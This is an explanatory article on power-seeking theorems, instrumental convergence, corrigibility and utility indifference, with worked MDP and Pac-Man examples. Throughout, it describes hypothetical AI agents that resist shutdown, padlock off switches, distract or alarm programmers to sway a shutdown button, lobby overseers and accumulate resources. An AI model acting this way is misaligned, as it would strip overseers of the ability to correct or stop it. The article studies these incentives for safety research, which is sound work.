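# Power-seeking theorems and agents indifferent to shutdown

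## What are power-seeking theorems, and why ask about agents indifferent to shutdown?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions serve an agent best across many possible goals. They show that, for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which it cannot do once it is shut down. AI risk researchers therefore cite the theorems as a formal reason to expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown and gather resources. Utility indifference is a design idea meant to prevent resistance to shutdown. It adjusts an agent's goals so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking its own shutdown. This raises the question of whether such an agent would still have reason to acquire money, computing power or materials.

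### Agents, rewards and decision processes

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A taxi driver is one example. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including where the cab is, how much fuel it has and what time it is. The *actions* are what the driver can do in that state, such as waiting at the station or driving to the airport. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the driver might end up in. The *reward* is a number for each state, here the takings from an hour spent in it.

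Suppose the station brings in 20 an hour. Driving to the airport uses up an hour with no takings, and after that the airport brings in 30 an hour indefinitely. Which is better depends on the *discount rate*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which the driver multiplies a reward for every hour of delay. At γ = 0.5 the station is worth 20 + 10 + 5 + …, which comes to 40, and the airport is worth 0 + 15 + 7.5 + …, which comes to 30. At γ = 0.9 the same sums give 200 and 270, so the airport wins. The switch happens at γ = 2/3. (The name is a bit unfortunate. A high discount rate in this convention means a patient agent, the reverse of what it means in finance.)

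A *utility function* assigns a number to a whole outcome, such as an entire shift, rather than to a single state. The discounted sum of rewards is one example, but a driver might instead care only about whether a particular passenger caught a plane. When the outcome is uncertain, the *expected utility* is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If there is a one-in-four chance that a strike wipes out the airport's takings, then at γ = 0.9 the airport's expected utility is 0.75 × 270 = 202.5, still slightly higher than the station's.

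A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward from every starting state. A *terminal state* is one the agent cannot leave, and modellers often use one to represent shutdown.

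### The informal argument

The idea behind the theorems predates them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, gave the example of a robot whose utility function counts the chess games it plays. The robot plays no more games once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly, even if the robot has no fear of death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the argument to one sentence and reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to friends, while adults in lecture audiences objected angrily.

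The talk argues separately that having more resources (space, time, matter and free energy) lets a system achieve more of almost any goal. A goal that is only about chess includes no concern for anyone hurt in the process.

An example with invented numbers shows that the argument for acquiring resources can hold even when the argument for resisting shutdown does not. Suppose the robot can play 10 games a day for ten days, but people plan to switch it off at the end of day five. Preventing the shutdown is worth 50 games. A second computer on day one would double the robot's rate of play, adding 100 games if it runs for all ten days and 50 if shutdown on day five is certain. A padlock for the off switch is useful only for preventing the shutdown, so it is worth 50 games to this robot but nothing to one that has no stake in whether the shutdown happens.

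Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that certain means, or instrumental values, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

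Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is a more general form of Omohundro's. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do something to further it if the agent still exists. His argument for acquiring resources is mostly different. He argues that mature technology could convert matter and energy into almost anything, so they would be useful for almost any goal. An agent that cared only about one small region of space could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better uses for the region. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, provided that it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. But some of the uses on Bostrom's list, such as backup systems and perimeter defences, are more about protecting what the agent already has than adding to what it can do.

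Bostrom notes, however, that an agent may not find raw materials worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to turn them into something useful, or if its rivals acquired them first. He also notes that a convergent reason doesn't make an agent's specific actions easy to predict, since a very capable agent might pursue the same means in ways nobody has thought of.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a further gap in the thesis by separating the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will actually pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare are also among those goals. Pursuing power is also a matter of degree, and includes both hoping for a monthly salary and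 seeking control over humanity. A proof that some resource is useful for most goals would settle the first claim, but not whether many agents will pursue power or how much of it they will seek.

### From argument to theorem

Critics of the informal argument have objected that it projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to clarify this dispute by posing a mathematical question. They take a Markov decision process without its reward function and ask which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions. ("Most" has a technical sense here, based on counting the ways to reassign the same rewards to different states.) Any tendency they find comes from the structure of the environment rather than from assumed instincts.

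Pac-Man illustrates the power-seeking theorems. Consider an agent that plays in the same maze with the same ghosts, but with a different reward function from the game's usual score. Dying leads to one frozen "game over" screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. So under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does best by not dying straight away, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the real Pac-Man score.

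*Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* lists results by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, by Turner and Tadepalli, and by Krakovna and Kramar alongside the theorem by Turner and colleagues. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result is the earliest and is separate from the others. Thorstad notes that the other two build on Turner and colleagues' model, so that model is the natural place to look for what the whole approach can and can't support.

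### The shutdown button

If most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown, an obvious response is to pick its goal with more care. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked into how one might do this. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they ask at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
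2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible as well.

Tolerating shutdown is only part of the first item, but Soares and colleagues concentrate on it, using the test case of an agent with a *shutdown button* that is supposed to make it stop. This is no problem for a simple program. The difficulty starts when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, keeping people away from the button, talking them out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. The button is a toy model of correction in general, and nobody in this work expects to put literal buttons on advanced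 AI systems. The model is useful because shutdown is about the crudest correction there is.

Soares and colleagues would rather have an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown than one that loses utility whenever it interferes with the button. They think penalties are the wrong approach because an agent that is penalized for resisting, but still has a reason to resist, has a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalty's definition misses. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

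Utility indifference, a technique credited to Stuart Armstrong, tries to make an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. It compensates the agent if someone presses the button, so that the agent expects the same utility either way. A *shutdown-indifferent agent* should then gain nothing by preventing or causing the press, and should otherwise pursue the goal its designers gave it, called its *baseline utility* or U_N.

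As Soares and colleagues warn, this falls well short of corrigibility. The fourth item requires the agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to the systems it builds, but their version of indifference gives it no incentive to do so. Plenty of later work has a narrower target. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, for example, Thorstad (2026) discusses only problems close to the first item and sets aside deception, repair and preservation.

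None of the four items refers to resources. An agent could fully satisfy the first three while buying every computer it can afford. The fourth would rule out only acquisitions that took away the programmers' ability to correct the agent.

### Does resource acquisition depend on shutdown avoidance?

Turner and colleagues use their theorems to argue for their best-known conclusion, shutdown avoidance. Their claim about resource acquisition is a conjecture. In the closing discussion, right after a passage on agents that stop people from deactivating them, they write that "extrapolating from our results, we conjecture" that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent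 AI agents would seek power.

Thorstad complains that they make this step "without extended argument", which seems fair. At least two arguments could fill this gap, and they lead to opposite conclusions about a shutdown-indifferent agent.

On one reading, an agent acquires resources such as money, copies of itself and influence so that nobody can switch it off, like the padlock in the chess example. On this reading, if designers make the agent indifferent to shutdown, they also remove its reason to acquire resources.

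On the other reading, shutdown is just an extreme case of losing options, and having resources is another way of having more options. The case for expecting agents to acquire resources then doesn't depend on the shutdown button. The robot that is indifferent to its off switch still plays twice as many games with a second computer, and the theorems might still apply to the choice of whether to have that computer.

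The second reading looks more natural given how Bostrom and Omohundro argued, but it doesn't follow automatically from the theorems. They are about most goals, and may fail for the goal of a shutdown-indifferent agent, which is specially designed to include a compensating amount that depends on the agent's own expectations. The theorems also don't represent resources separately. They are about states and the transitions between them, so someone has to show that owning a second computer opens up more of these in the sense the theorems require. Whether resource acquisition persists without shutdown avoidance therefore depends on which of the theorems' conditions a shutdown-indifferent agent still meets, and on whether the results that remain apply to resources.

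## What exactly do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues prove four relevant results. Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 compare states and actions at any discount rate. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern agents that maximise long-run average reward, and the well-known conclusion about avoiding shutdown depends on Corollary 6.14. A 2022 follow-up drops the requirement that the agent be optimal.

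### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment of eight states. The agent begins at *start*, where it has three actions. One leads to *off*, a terminal state that represents shutdown. Another leads left to L0, the entrance to a room with inner states L1 and L2, and the third leads right to R0, the entrance to a room with inner states R1 and R2. Once inside a room, the agent can move back and forth between the two inner states but can never return to *start*. It can stay in L1, R1 or R2 indefinitely, but from L2 it must move to L1 at the next step. The rooms are otherwise identical.

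The *visit distribution* of a policy records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits discounted. In symbols, for a policy π that begins in state s,

f(π, s) = Σ γᵗ × (the probability of being in each state at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

An agent that starts in L1 with γ = 0.5 makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to L1 if it stays there. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. With a reward of 3 in L1 and 9 in L2, staying is worth 6 and alternating is worth 4 + 6 = 10.

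In the theorems, the "options" at s are F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from s. F(*off*) has one member, F(L1) has two, and F(R1) has three (stay in R1, alternate, or move to R2 and stay there). From *start*, one visit distribution goes through *off*, four go left and six go right.

Alternating between R1 and R2 is never the only best plan, because staying in whichever state has the higher reward does at least as well. Turner and colleagues call the visit distribution of such a plan *dominated*, and write F_nd(s) for the set of visit distributions from s that are strictly best for some reward function and discount rate. Alternating between L1 and L2, however, gives a distribution in F_nd(L1), because when the reward is in L2, the agent has no better way to get it.

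### POWER

POWER is an average of how well an optimal agent can do from a state, taken over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per future step, since the discounts γ + γ² + … add up to γ/(1 − γ). Without that factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

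Suppose that D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in *off* gets the same reward forever, so the POWER of *off* is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent in R1 can spend every future step in the better of R1 and R2, so the POWER of R1 is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. The POWER of L1 is between these, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect the reward in L2 only every other step.

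If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So for a patient agent, only moves it can't immediately undo can change POWER much.

These numbers depend on D, though. If D puts all its probability on the goal that rewards *off* with 1 and everything else with 0, then *off* has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. So R1 doesn't have more POWER than *off* under every D, and Turner and colleagues need a way to say that it does for most goals without favouring one distribution.

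### Orbits, "most" and copies

The theorems compare each goal with rearrangements of itself. The *orbit* of a reward function consists of all the reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If there are eight states, each with a different reward, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has only eight. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by rearranging every reward function in it the same way. A single known goal counts as a distribution that puts all its probability on one reward function, so the theorems don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

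An inequality *holds for most goals* if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy the reverse. In symbols, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every D,

The orbit of D contains at least as many elements D′ with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) as with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split satisfies it, and so does an orbit consisting entirely of ties. It guarantees only that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for at least half the members of each orbit. Turner and colleagues therefore add a condition to each result under which the converse fails. When the converse fails, at least one orbit has more members for which f₁ is larger than members for which f₂ is larger.

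The environment must also have the right symmetry. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Mathematicians call such a relabelling, which undoes itself when repeated, an *involution*. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the two visit distributions in F(L1) into two of the three in F(R1), so F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1).

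Most goals don't always favour the side with more options. Suppose that going left leads to outcome X for certain, while going right offers two gambles, one with a 30% chance of Y and a 70% chance of Z, the other with the chances reversed. The right has more options, but relabelling the outcomes can't turn the certain outcome on the left into either gamble. Now assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways. When X is worth 10, the best gamble is worth 6.3, and when X is worth 9, the best gamble is worth 7. Going right is better only when X is worth 0, so four of the six goals favour the side with fewer options.

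### The results that hold at every discount rate

*Proposition 6.6.* If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1 and all distributions with bounded rewards. If F_nd(s) also includes a visit distribution outside that copy, the reverse relation, POWER(s′, γ) ≥most POWER(s, γ), fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

In words, if the agent can do everything from s that is worth doing from s′, up to relabelling, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of goals. In the example, this puts R1 above L1 and both above *off*. The result compares only two states at a time, so the members of an orbit that put R1 above L1 need not be the ones that put L1 above *off*.

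*Proposition 6.9* is about actions. Let F_a be the visit distributions of policies that take action a in state s, and F_a′ the same for a′. Suppose that F_a contains a copy of F_a′. Then, for every γ from 0 to 1:

1. If the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′, then for most distributions with bounded rewards, a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′.
2. If the agent, starting from s, can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one), then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P is the probability that the action is optimal for a goal drawn from D.

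For γ strictly between 0 and 1, both converses fail if F_a includes a visit distribution that lies outside the copy and is non-dominated among all the options at s. The condition in part 2 prevents a swap of rewards from also changing the value of another action.

For a single goal, P is 1 if the action is optimal and 0 if it isn't. In the example, going right satisfies all of these conditions relative to going left. Swapping L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the four visit distributions on the left into four of the six on the right. The other two include the one from going straight to R2 and staying there, which is strictly best for some goals.

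The proof works by swapping rewards. Take a goal for which the best plan on the left is worth A and the best plan on the right is worth B. Swap the rewards between the rooms, and call the new values A′ and B′. Every plan on the left has a counterpart on the right that now earns what the original used to earn, so B′ is at least A. And because the swap undoes itself, any plan on the left now earns what its counterpart on the right used to earn, so A′ is at most B. If the original goal favoured the left, so that A > B, then

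B′ ≥ A > B ≥ A′

and the new goal favours the right. Different goals remain different after the swap, so each goal that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because some plans on the right have no counterpart on the left. The table below shows this for two goals at γ = 0.9. All rewards not listed are 0.

| Rewards | Value of going left | Value of going right |
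| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 = 10, R1 = 8 | 81 | 64.8 |
| The same goal after the swap: R1 = 10, L1 = 8 | 64.8 | 81 |
| R2 = 10, L2 = 8 | 34.1 | 81 |
| The same goal after the swap: L2 = 10, R2 = 8 | 42.6 | 64.8 |

The swap turns the goal that favours the left into one that favours the right. But the goal that rewards R2 and L2 favours the right before and after the swap, because the agent can stay in R2 but can visit L2 only every other step.

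Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample that optimal agents don't seek POWER by definition, though Proposition 6.9 might suggest that they do. In another small environment with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This is possible because POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals that can be achieved very well from a state can raise its POWER even if going elsewhere is better for most goals.

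### Why shutdown needs a separate result

Neither proposition shows that most goals favour going right over shutting down. Thorstad reads the theorems as proving this at every discount rate, but the containment condition fails. After choosing shutdown, the agent is in *off* from the next step onwards. Any plan that goes right spends one step in R0 and then has to move to another state. Relabelling can't make a plan that visits two states match a plan that visits one.

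This isn't just a gap in the proof. Consider goals that give two of the eight states a reward of 0 and the other six a reward of 1. There are 28 of them, and they form a single orbit. Shutting down is strictly better than going right for seven of them: the six in which R0 has a reward of 0 and *off* doesn't, and the one in which R1 and R2 are both worth 0. Going right is optimal and shutting down isn't for only six, in which *off* is worth 0 and so is some state other than R0. The remaining 15 don't count either way. So shutdown wins by seven to six, and it does so at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. (If the agent may go to either room, avoiding shutdown is ahead by seven to two, so the example doesn't show that shutdown is generally attractive.)

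Turner and colleagues get around the problem by ignoring what happens along the way. A *recurrent state distribution*, or RSD, is the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run:

RSD(s) = the set of limits of (1 − γ) × f(π, s) as γ approaches 1, over all policies π.

Six RSDs are possible from *start*: all of the time in *off*, L1, R1 or R2, or half in each of the two inner states of one room. The entrances aren't included because the agent passes through them only once. An *average-optimal* policy is one whose RSD gives the highest average reward, whichever state the agent begins in.

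*Theorem 6.13.* Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that every non-dominated RSD outside both sets gives zero probability to every state that any member of D or D′ gives positive probability. Then P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average), where P is the probability that some average-optimal policy has an RSD in the set. If D includes a non-dominated RSD that isn't part of the copy, the reverse inequality, P(D′, average) ≥most P(D, average), does not hold.

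All of these conditions hold when D consists of R1 and R2 and D′ consists of *off*. The result for the 28 goals above was seven to six in favor of shutdown, but here it is seven to one in favor of going right, because an agent that cares only about its long-run average doesn't mind spending a step in R0.

This also means "average reward" and "γ close to 1" aren't interchangeable. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work.

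*Corollary 6.14* applies the theorem to states in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent, starting from s, could settle permanently in x and could also settle permanently in some other state, then

P(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P(x, average).

The converse fails if the agent could settle in a third state. In the example, it could settle in *off*, L1, R1 or R2.

Corollary 6.14 is about where the agent ends up, not the states it visits on the way. A robot might pass through the middle of a room even if that would be a poor place to stand forever. But an agent can't leave a terminal state such as *off*, so if it ends up anywhere else, it must have avoided *off* altogether. This is how the corollary leads to shutdown avoidance.

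In the eight-state environment, the tendency is quite strong. If all eight rewards are different, shutdown can be average-optimal only when *off* has a higher reward than L1, R1 and R2, which happens in a quarter of the arrangements. So at most 10,080 of the 40,320 goals in such an orbit favour shutdown. Thorstad gives a goal that favours shutdown, with a reward of 3 for *off*, 2 for L1 and L2, 1 for R1 and R2, and 0 for the rest. Swapping the reward of *off* with that of an inner state on the right gives a goal that favours going right, and swapping it with that of an inner state on the left gives a goal that favours going left.

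### Why the agent doesn't have to be optimal

The swapping arguments all depend on the agent's choice changing when the rewards change places, but not very much on the agent choosing the best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this observation to prove a more general theorem.

They use a version of Pac-Man with three possible outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Take a utility function that gives the three outcomes 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Its orbit has six members:

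| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice of a maximiser | Choice of a satisficer with a threshold of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | death or cherry, 50% each |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | death or cherry, 50% each |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | cherry or apple, 50% each |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | death or apple, 50% each |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | cherry or apple, 50% each |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | death or apple, 50% each |

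The maximiser survives for four of the six utility functions. The other two make death the best outcome, but in each of them, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes that fruit the best outcome.

Let A be one set of outcomes (here, death) and B another (the two fruits). Let θ be the *goal parameter*, meaning whatever input determines what the agent goes for, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in A. The decision procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation φ that works for every θ in the following sense:

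if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

Turner and Tadepalli prove in Proposition 3.4 that p(B | θ) ≥most p(A | θ) for every procedure of this kind. The same proof works as before, because each parameter that favours A has its own partner that favours B.

To get a stronger result, they count how many partners each parameter has. Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration. Under Definition 3.5, a procedure is *multiply retargetable*, with multiplicity n, if for each orbit one can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every θ in that orbit (and in Θ) that favours A:

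1. Every one of the permutations makes the procedure favour B, so that p(B | φᵢθ) > p(A | φᵢθ) for each i.
2. Every permuted parameter φᵢθ is itself in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter. That is, φᵢθ ≠ φⱼθ′ whenever i ≠ j, for any θ′ in the orbit that favours A.

*Theorem 3.6.* If a procedure is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n, then in every orbit within Θ, at least n times as many parameters strictly favour B as strictly favour A.

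The proof works by counting parameters. Each parameter that favours A yields n parameters in Θ that favour B. No parameter is counted twice, because a single permutation never sends two parameters to the same place and condition 3 rules out overlaps between different permutations. So at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours B or is indifferent. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, which gives the four-to-two split in the table. Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether more of these swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency, and the theorem confirms that they do.

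Condition 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose Pac-Man's designers will only use the two utility functions in the table that give death a value of 10. Pac-Man is still retargetable in the ordinary sense, since swapping the utilities would change what he does. But every swap leads to a utility function the designers would never use, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Pac-Man chooses death under every goal in Θ.

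The last column of the table is for a *satisficer*, an agent that picks at random among all the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always has two acceptable outcomes. When death is worth 0, both are fruits and it survives for certain. Otherwise one of them is death, and it has a 50% chance of dying. So two of the six utility functions strictly favour survival, none strictly favours death and four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli's caption puts the share that strictly favours survival at two-thirds, but their own figures give one-third. This is consistent with the theorem, since two is at least twice zero, but it shows how much leaving out ties can matter. A satisficer that accepts a 50% chance of death under most of its possible goals doesn't have a strong drive to stay alive.

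A satisficer is retargetable because it considers only how much utility each outcome has, not which outcome it is. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, their chances of being chosen swap too. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options is also retargetable, provided that B contains n copies of A and that the swaps involved leave the full set of available options unchanged. Examples include agents that minimise utility and *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and the simplest version of this rule, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks the best outcome 99.3% of the time.

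A retargetable procedure doesn't need to involve utilities. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice to survival, so five times as many numbers lead to survival as to death. In a post about the paper, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner describes retargetability as the key mechanism behind the 2021 results and the focus on optimal policies as a red herring for alignment.

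But not every procedure qualifies. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" chooser, which picks death regardless of its parameter. Changing its utility function has no effect, so it picks death for every member of every orbit, even though there are twice as many fruits. The extra options matter only if changing something about the agent can lead it to choose them.

The theorems can also give opposite answers depending on whether goals assign rewards to actions or to their consequences. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If the agent's goal assigns rewards to the first action itself, goals that favour one of the other four actions outnumber goals that favour climbing down by at least four to one. If the goal instead assigns rewards to the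 situations that result, most goals favour climbing down, because it leads to many more situations.

### The assumptions

The results rely on the following assumptions, though not every result needs all of them.

1. **Finite states.** The 2021 results require a finite number of states and actions. Theorem 3.6 does not itself require a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

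2. **Reward attached to states.** In the 2021 model, the agent's total is a discounted sum or long-run average of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state. It makes no difference how the agent got there or what it expected to happen. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* counts this as a fairly specific assumption about an agent's final goals. The 2022 results allow utility to depend on other kinds of outcome, such as an entire history, but the tendency they predict is then a tendency towards larger sets of those outcomes.

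3. **Known dynamics.** The agent can see which state it is in, and its policy is optimal given the true probabilities of moving between states. Those probabilities also stay fixed while the rewards change places, so the environment can't depend on which goal the agent has.

4. **Containing a copy.** The larger set of options must include a relabelled version of the smaller one. Proposition 6.9 (for optimal actions) and Theorem 6.13 also require that other options don't overlap with the two sets under comparison.

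5. **A goal set closed under the permutations used.** Whenever the proof swaps the rewards of a goal, the result must also be one of the goals under consideration. The 2021 results meet this condition by allowing every reward function, and the 2022 theorem includes it as condition 2.

6. **Retargetability.** Permuting the goal parameter must be able to change the agent's choice from the smaller set to the larger one. In the 2021 results, optimality together with assumption 4 guarantees this.

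7. **Strict counting.** "Most" compares the number of goals that strictly favour each side and leaves out ties. It also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, whether or not anyone would be likely to build an agent with that goal.

8. **Average reward, for Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14.** The agent must care only about its long-run average and not about rewards it collects on the way. The 2021 argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown depends on this assumption, while the comparison between the left and right rooms in Proposition 6.9 does not.

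## How is an agent made indifferent to shutdown, and what does it then maximise?

Whether the power-seeking theorems apply to a shutdown-indifferent agent depends on what it maximises, which depends on how its designers made it indifferent.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The obvious approach, rewarding the agent for shutting down, can fail in two ways. Suppose the agent pursues its baseline utility as long as nobody presses the shutdown button, and gets a fixed reward, c, for shutting down once somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if c is too low, the agent will give something up to prevent the press (Theorem 1), and if c is too high, it will give something up to cause it (Theorem 2).

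Suppose an agent expects a baseline utility of 8 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It could distract the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either would take some effort and lower its baseline utility from 8 to 7. The expected utilities are:

| Reward for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Distract the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
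| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 10 | 7.5 | 11.5 |

At a reward of 1, the agent does best by distracting the programmers, and at 12 it does best by alarming them. Soares and colleagues consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get someone else to press it.

More generally, let v be the baseline utility the agent expects if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and q the chance of a press in that case. Let χ be the cost of interfering and δ the amount by which interference changes the chance of a press. Comparing the expected utilities shows that preventing the press pays if

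c < v − χ − (1 − q)χ/δ

and causing it pays if

c > v − χ + (1 − q)χ/δ.

In the example these thresholds are 5.75 and 8.25, so any reward between them is safe. But if the penalty for interfering is only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 7.775 and 8.025. As the penalty approaches zero, the only safe reward is 8, which is what the agent expects if nobody presses the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates a similar problem with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it should build electric cars. In any period, it can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven different rewards for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was 1.5 or less, and for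 an earlier one when it was 2.5 or more. It did not lobby at all when the reward was 2, the same as for a petrol car before the press.

Designers would have to find this balance before they switch the agent on. If they wait until the button is pressed to choose the reward, Holtman notes, the agent can lobby them about the reward instead. The balance also shifts over time. Suppose the designers correctly set the reward at 8, and the agent then wins a lottery that raises its baseline prospects to 20. Leaving the button alone is now worth 14, and distracting the programmers is worth 17.9. If its prospects fall to 2 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 5, and alarming the programmers is worth 7.3. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, attributes the difficulty to designers being unable to foresee the best plans that will be open to the agent. Holtman credits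 Armstrong with a way around this problem, having the agent calculate the balance itself.

### Armstrong's outside event

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a scenario in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A sufficiently intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person first. Armstrong wanted to remove the AI's reason for doing so without needing to understand its goals.

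The proposal makes the explosion depend on an outside event, X, such as a quantum measurement. With a fixed probability p, which can be very close to 1, the result is X = 1 and the explosives go off. Otherwise X = 0 and they don't. Let u be the AI's original utility function. Armstrong sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. In each group E, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds in which X = 1, weighted by probability, and U(E₀) the same for X = 0. The new utility function v is

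v(world) = u(world) if X = 0 or X never takes place,

v(world) = u(world) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1.

Suppose that, after some history, the AI expects a utility of 8 if it survives. If it blows up, two outcomes are equally likely, and the AI values them at 0 and 2. Their average is 1, so the formula adds 7 to each, making them worth 7 and 9. The AI still prefers the second outcome, but the explosion's expected utility is now 8, the same as survival's. Armstrong proves that an AI with this utility function makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p, so it has no reason to worry about explosives that are almost certain to work.

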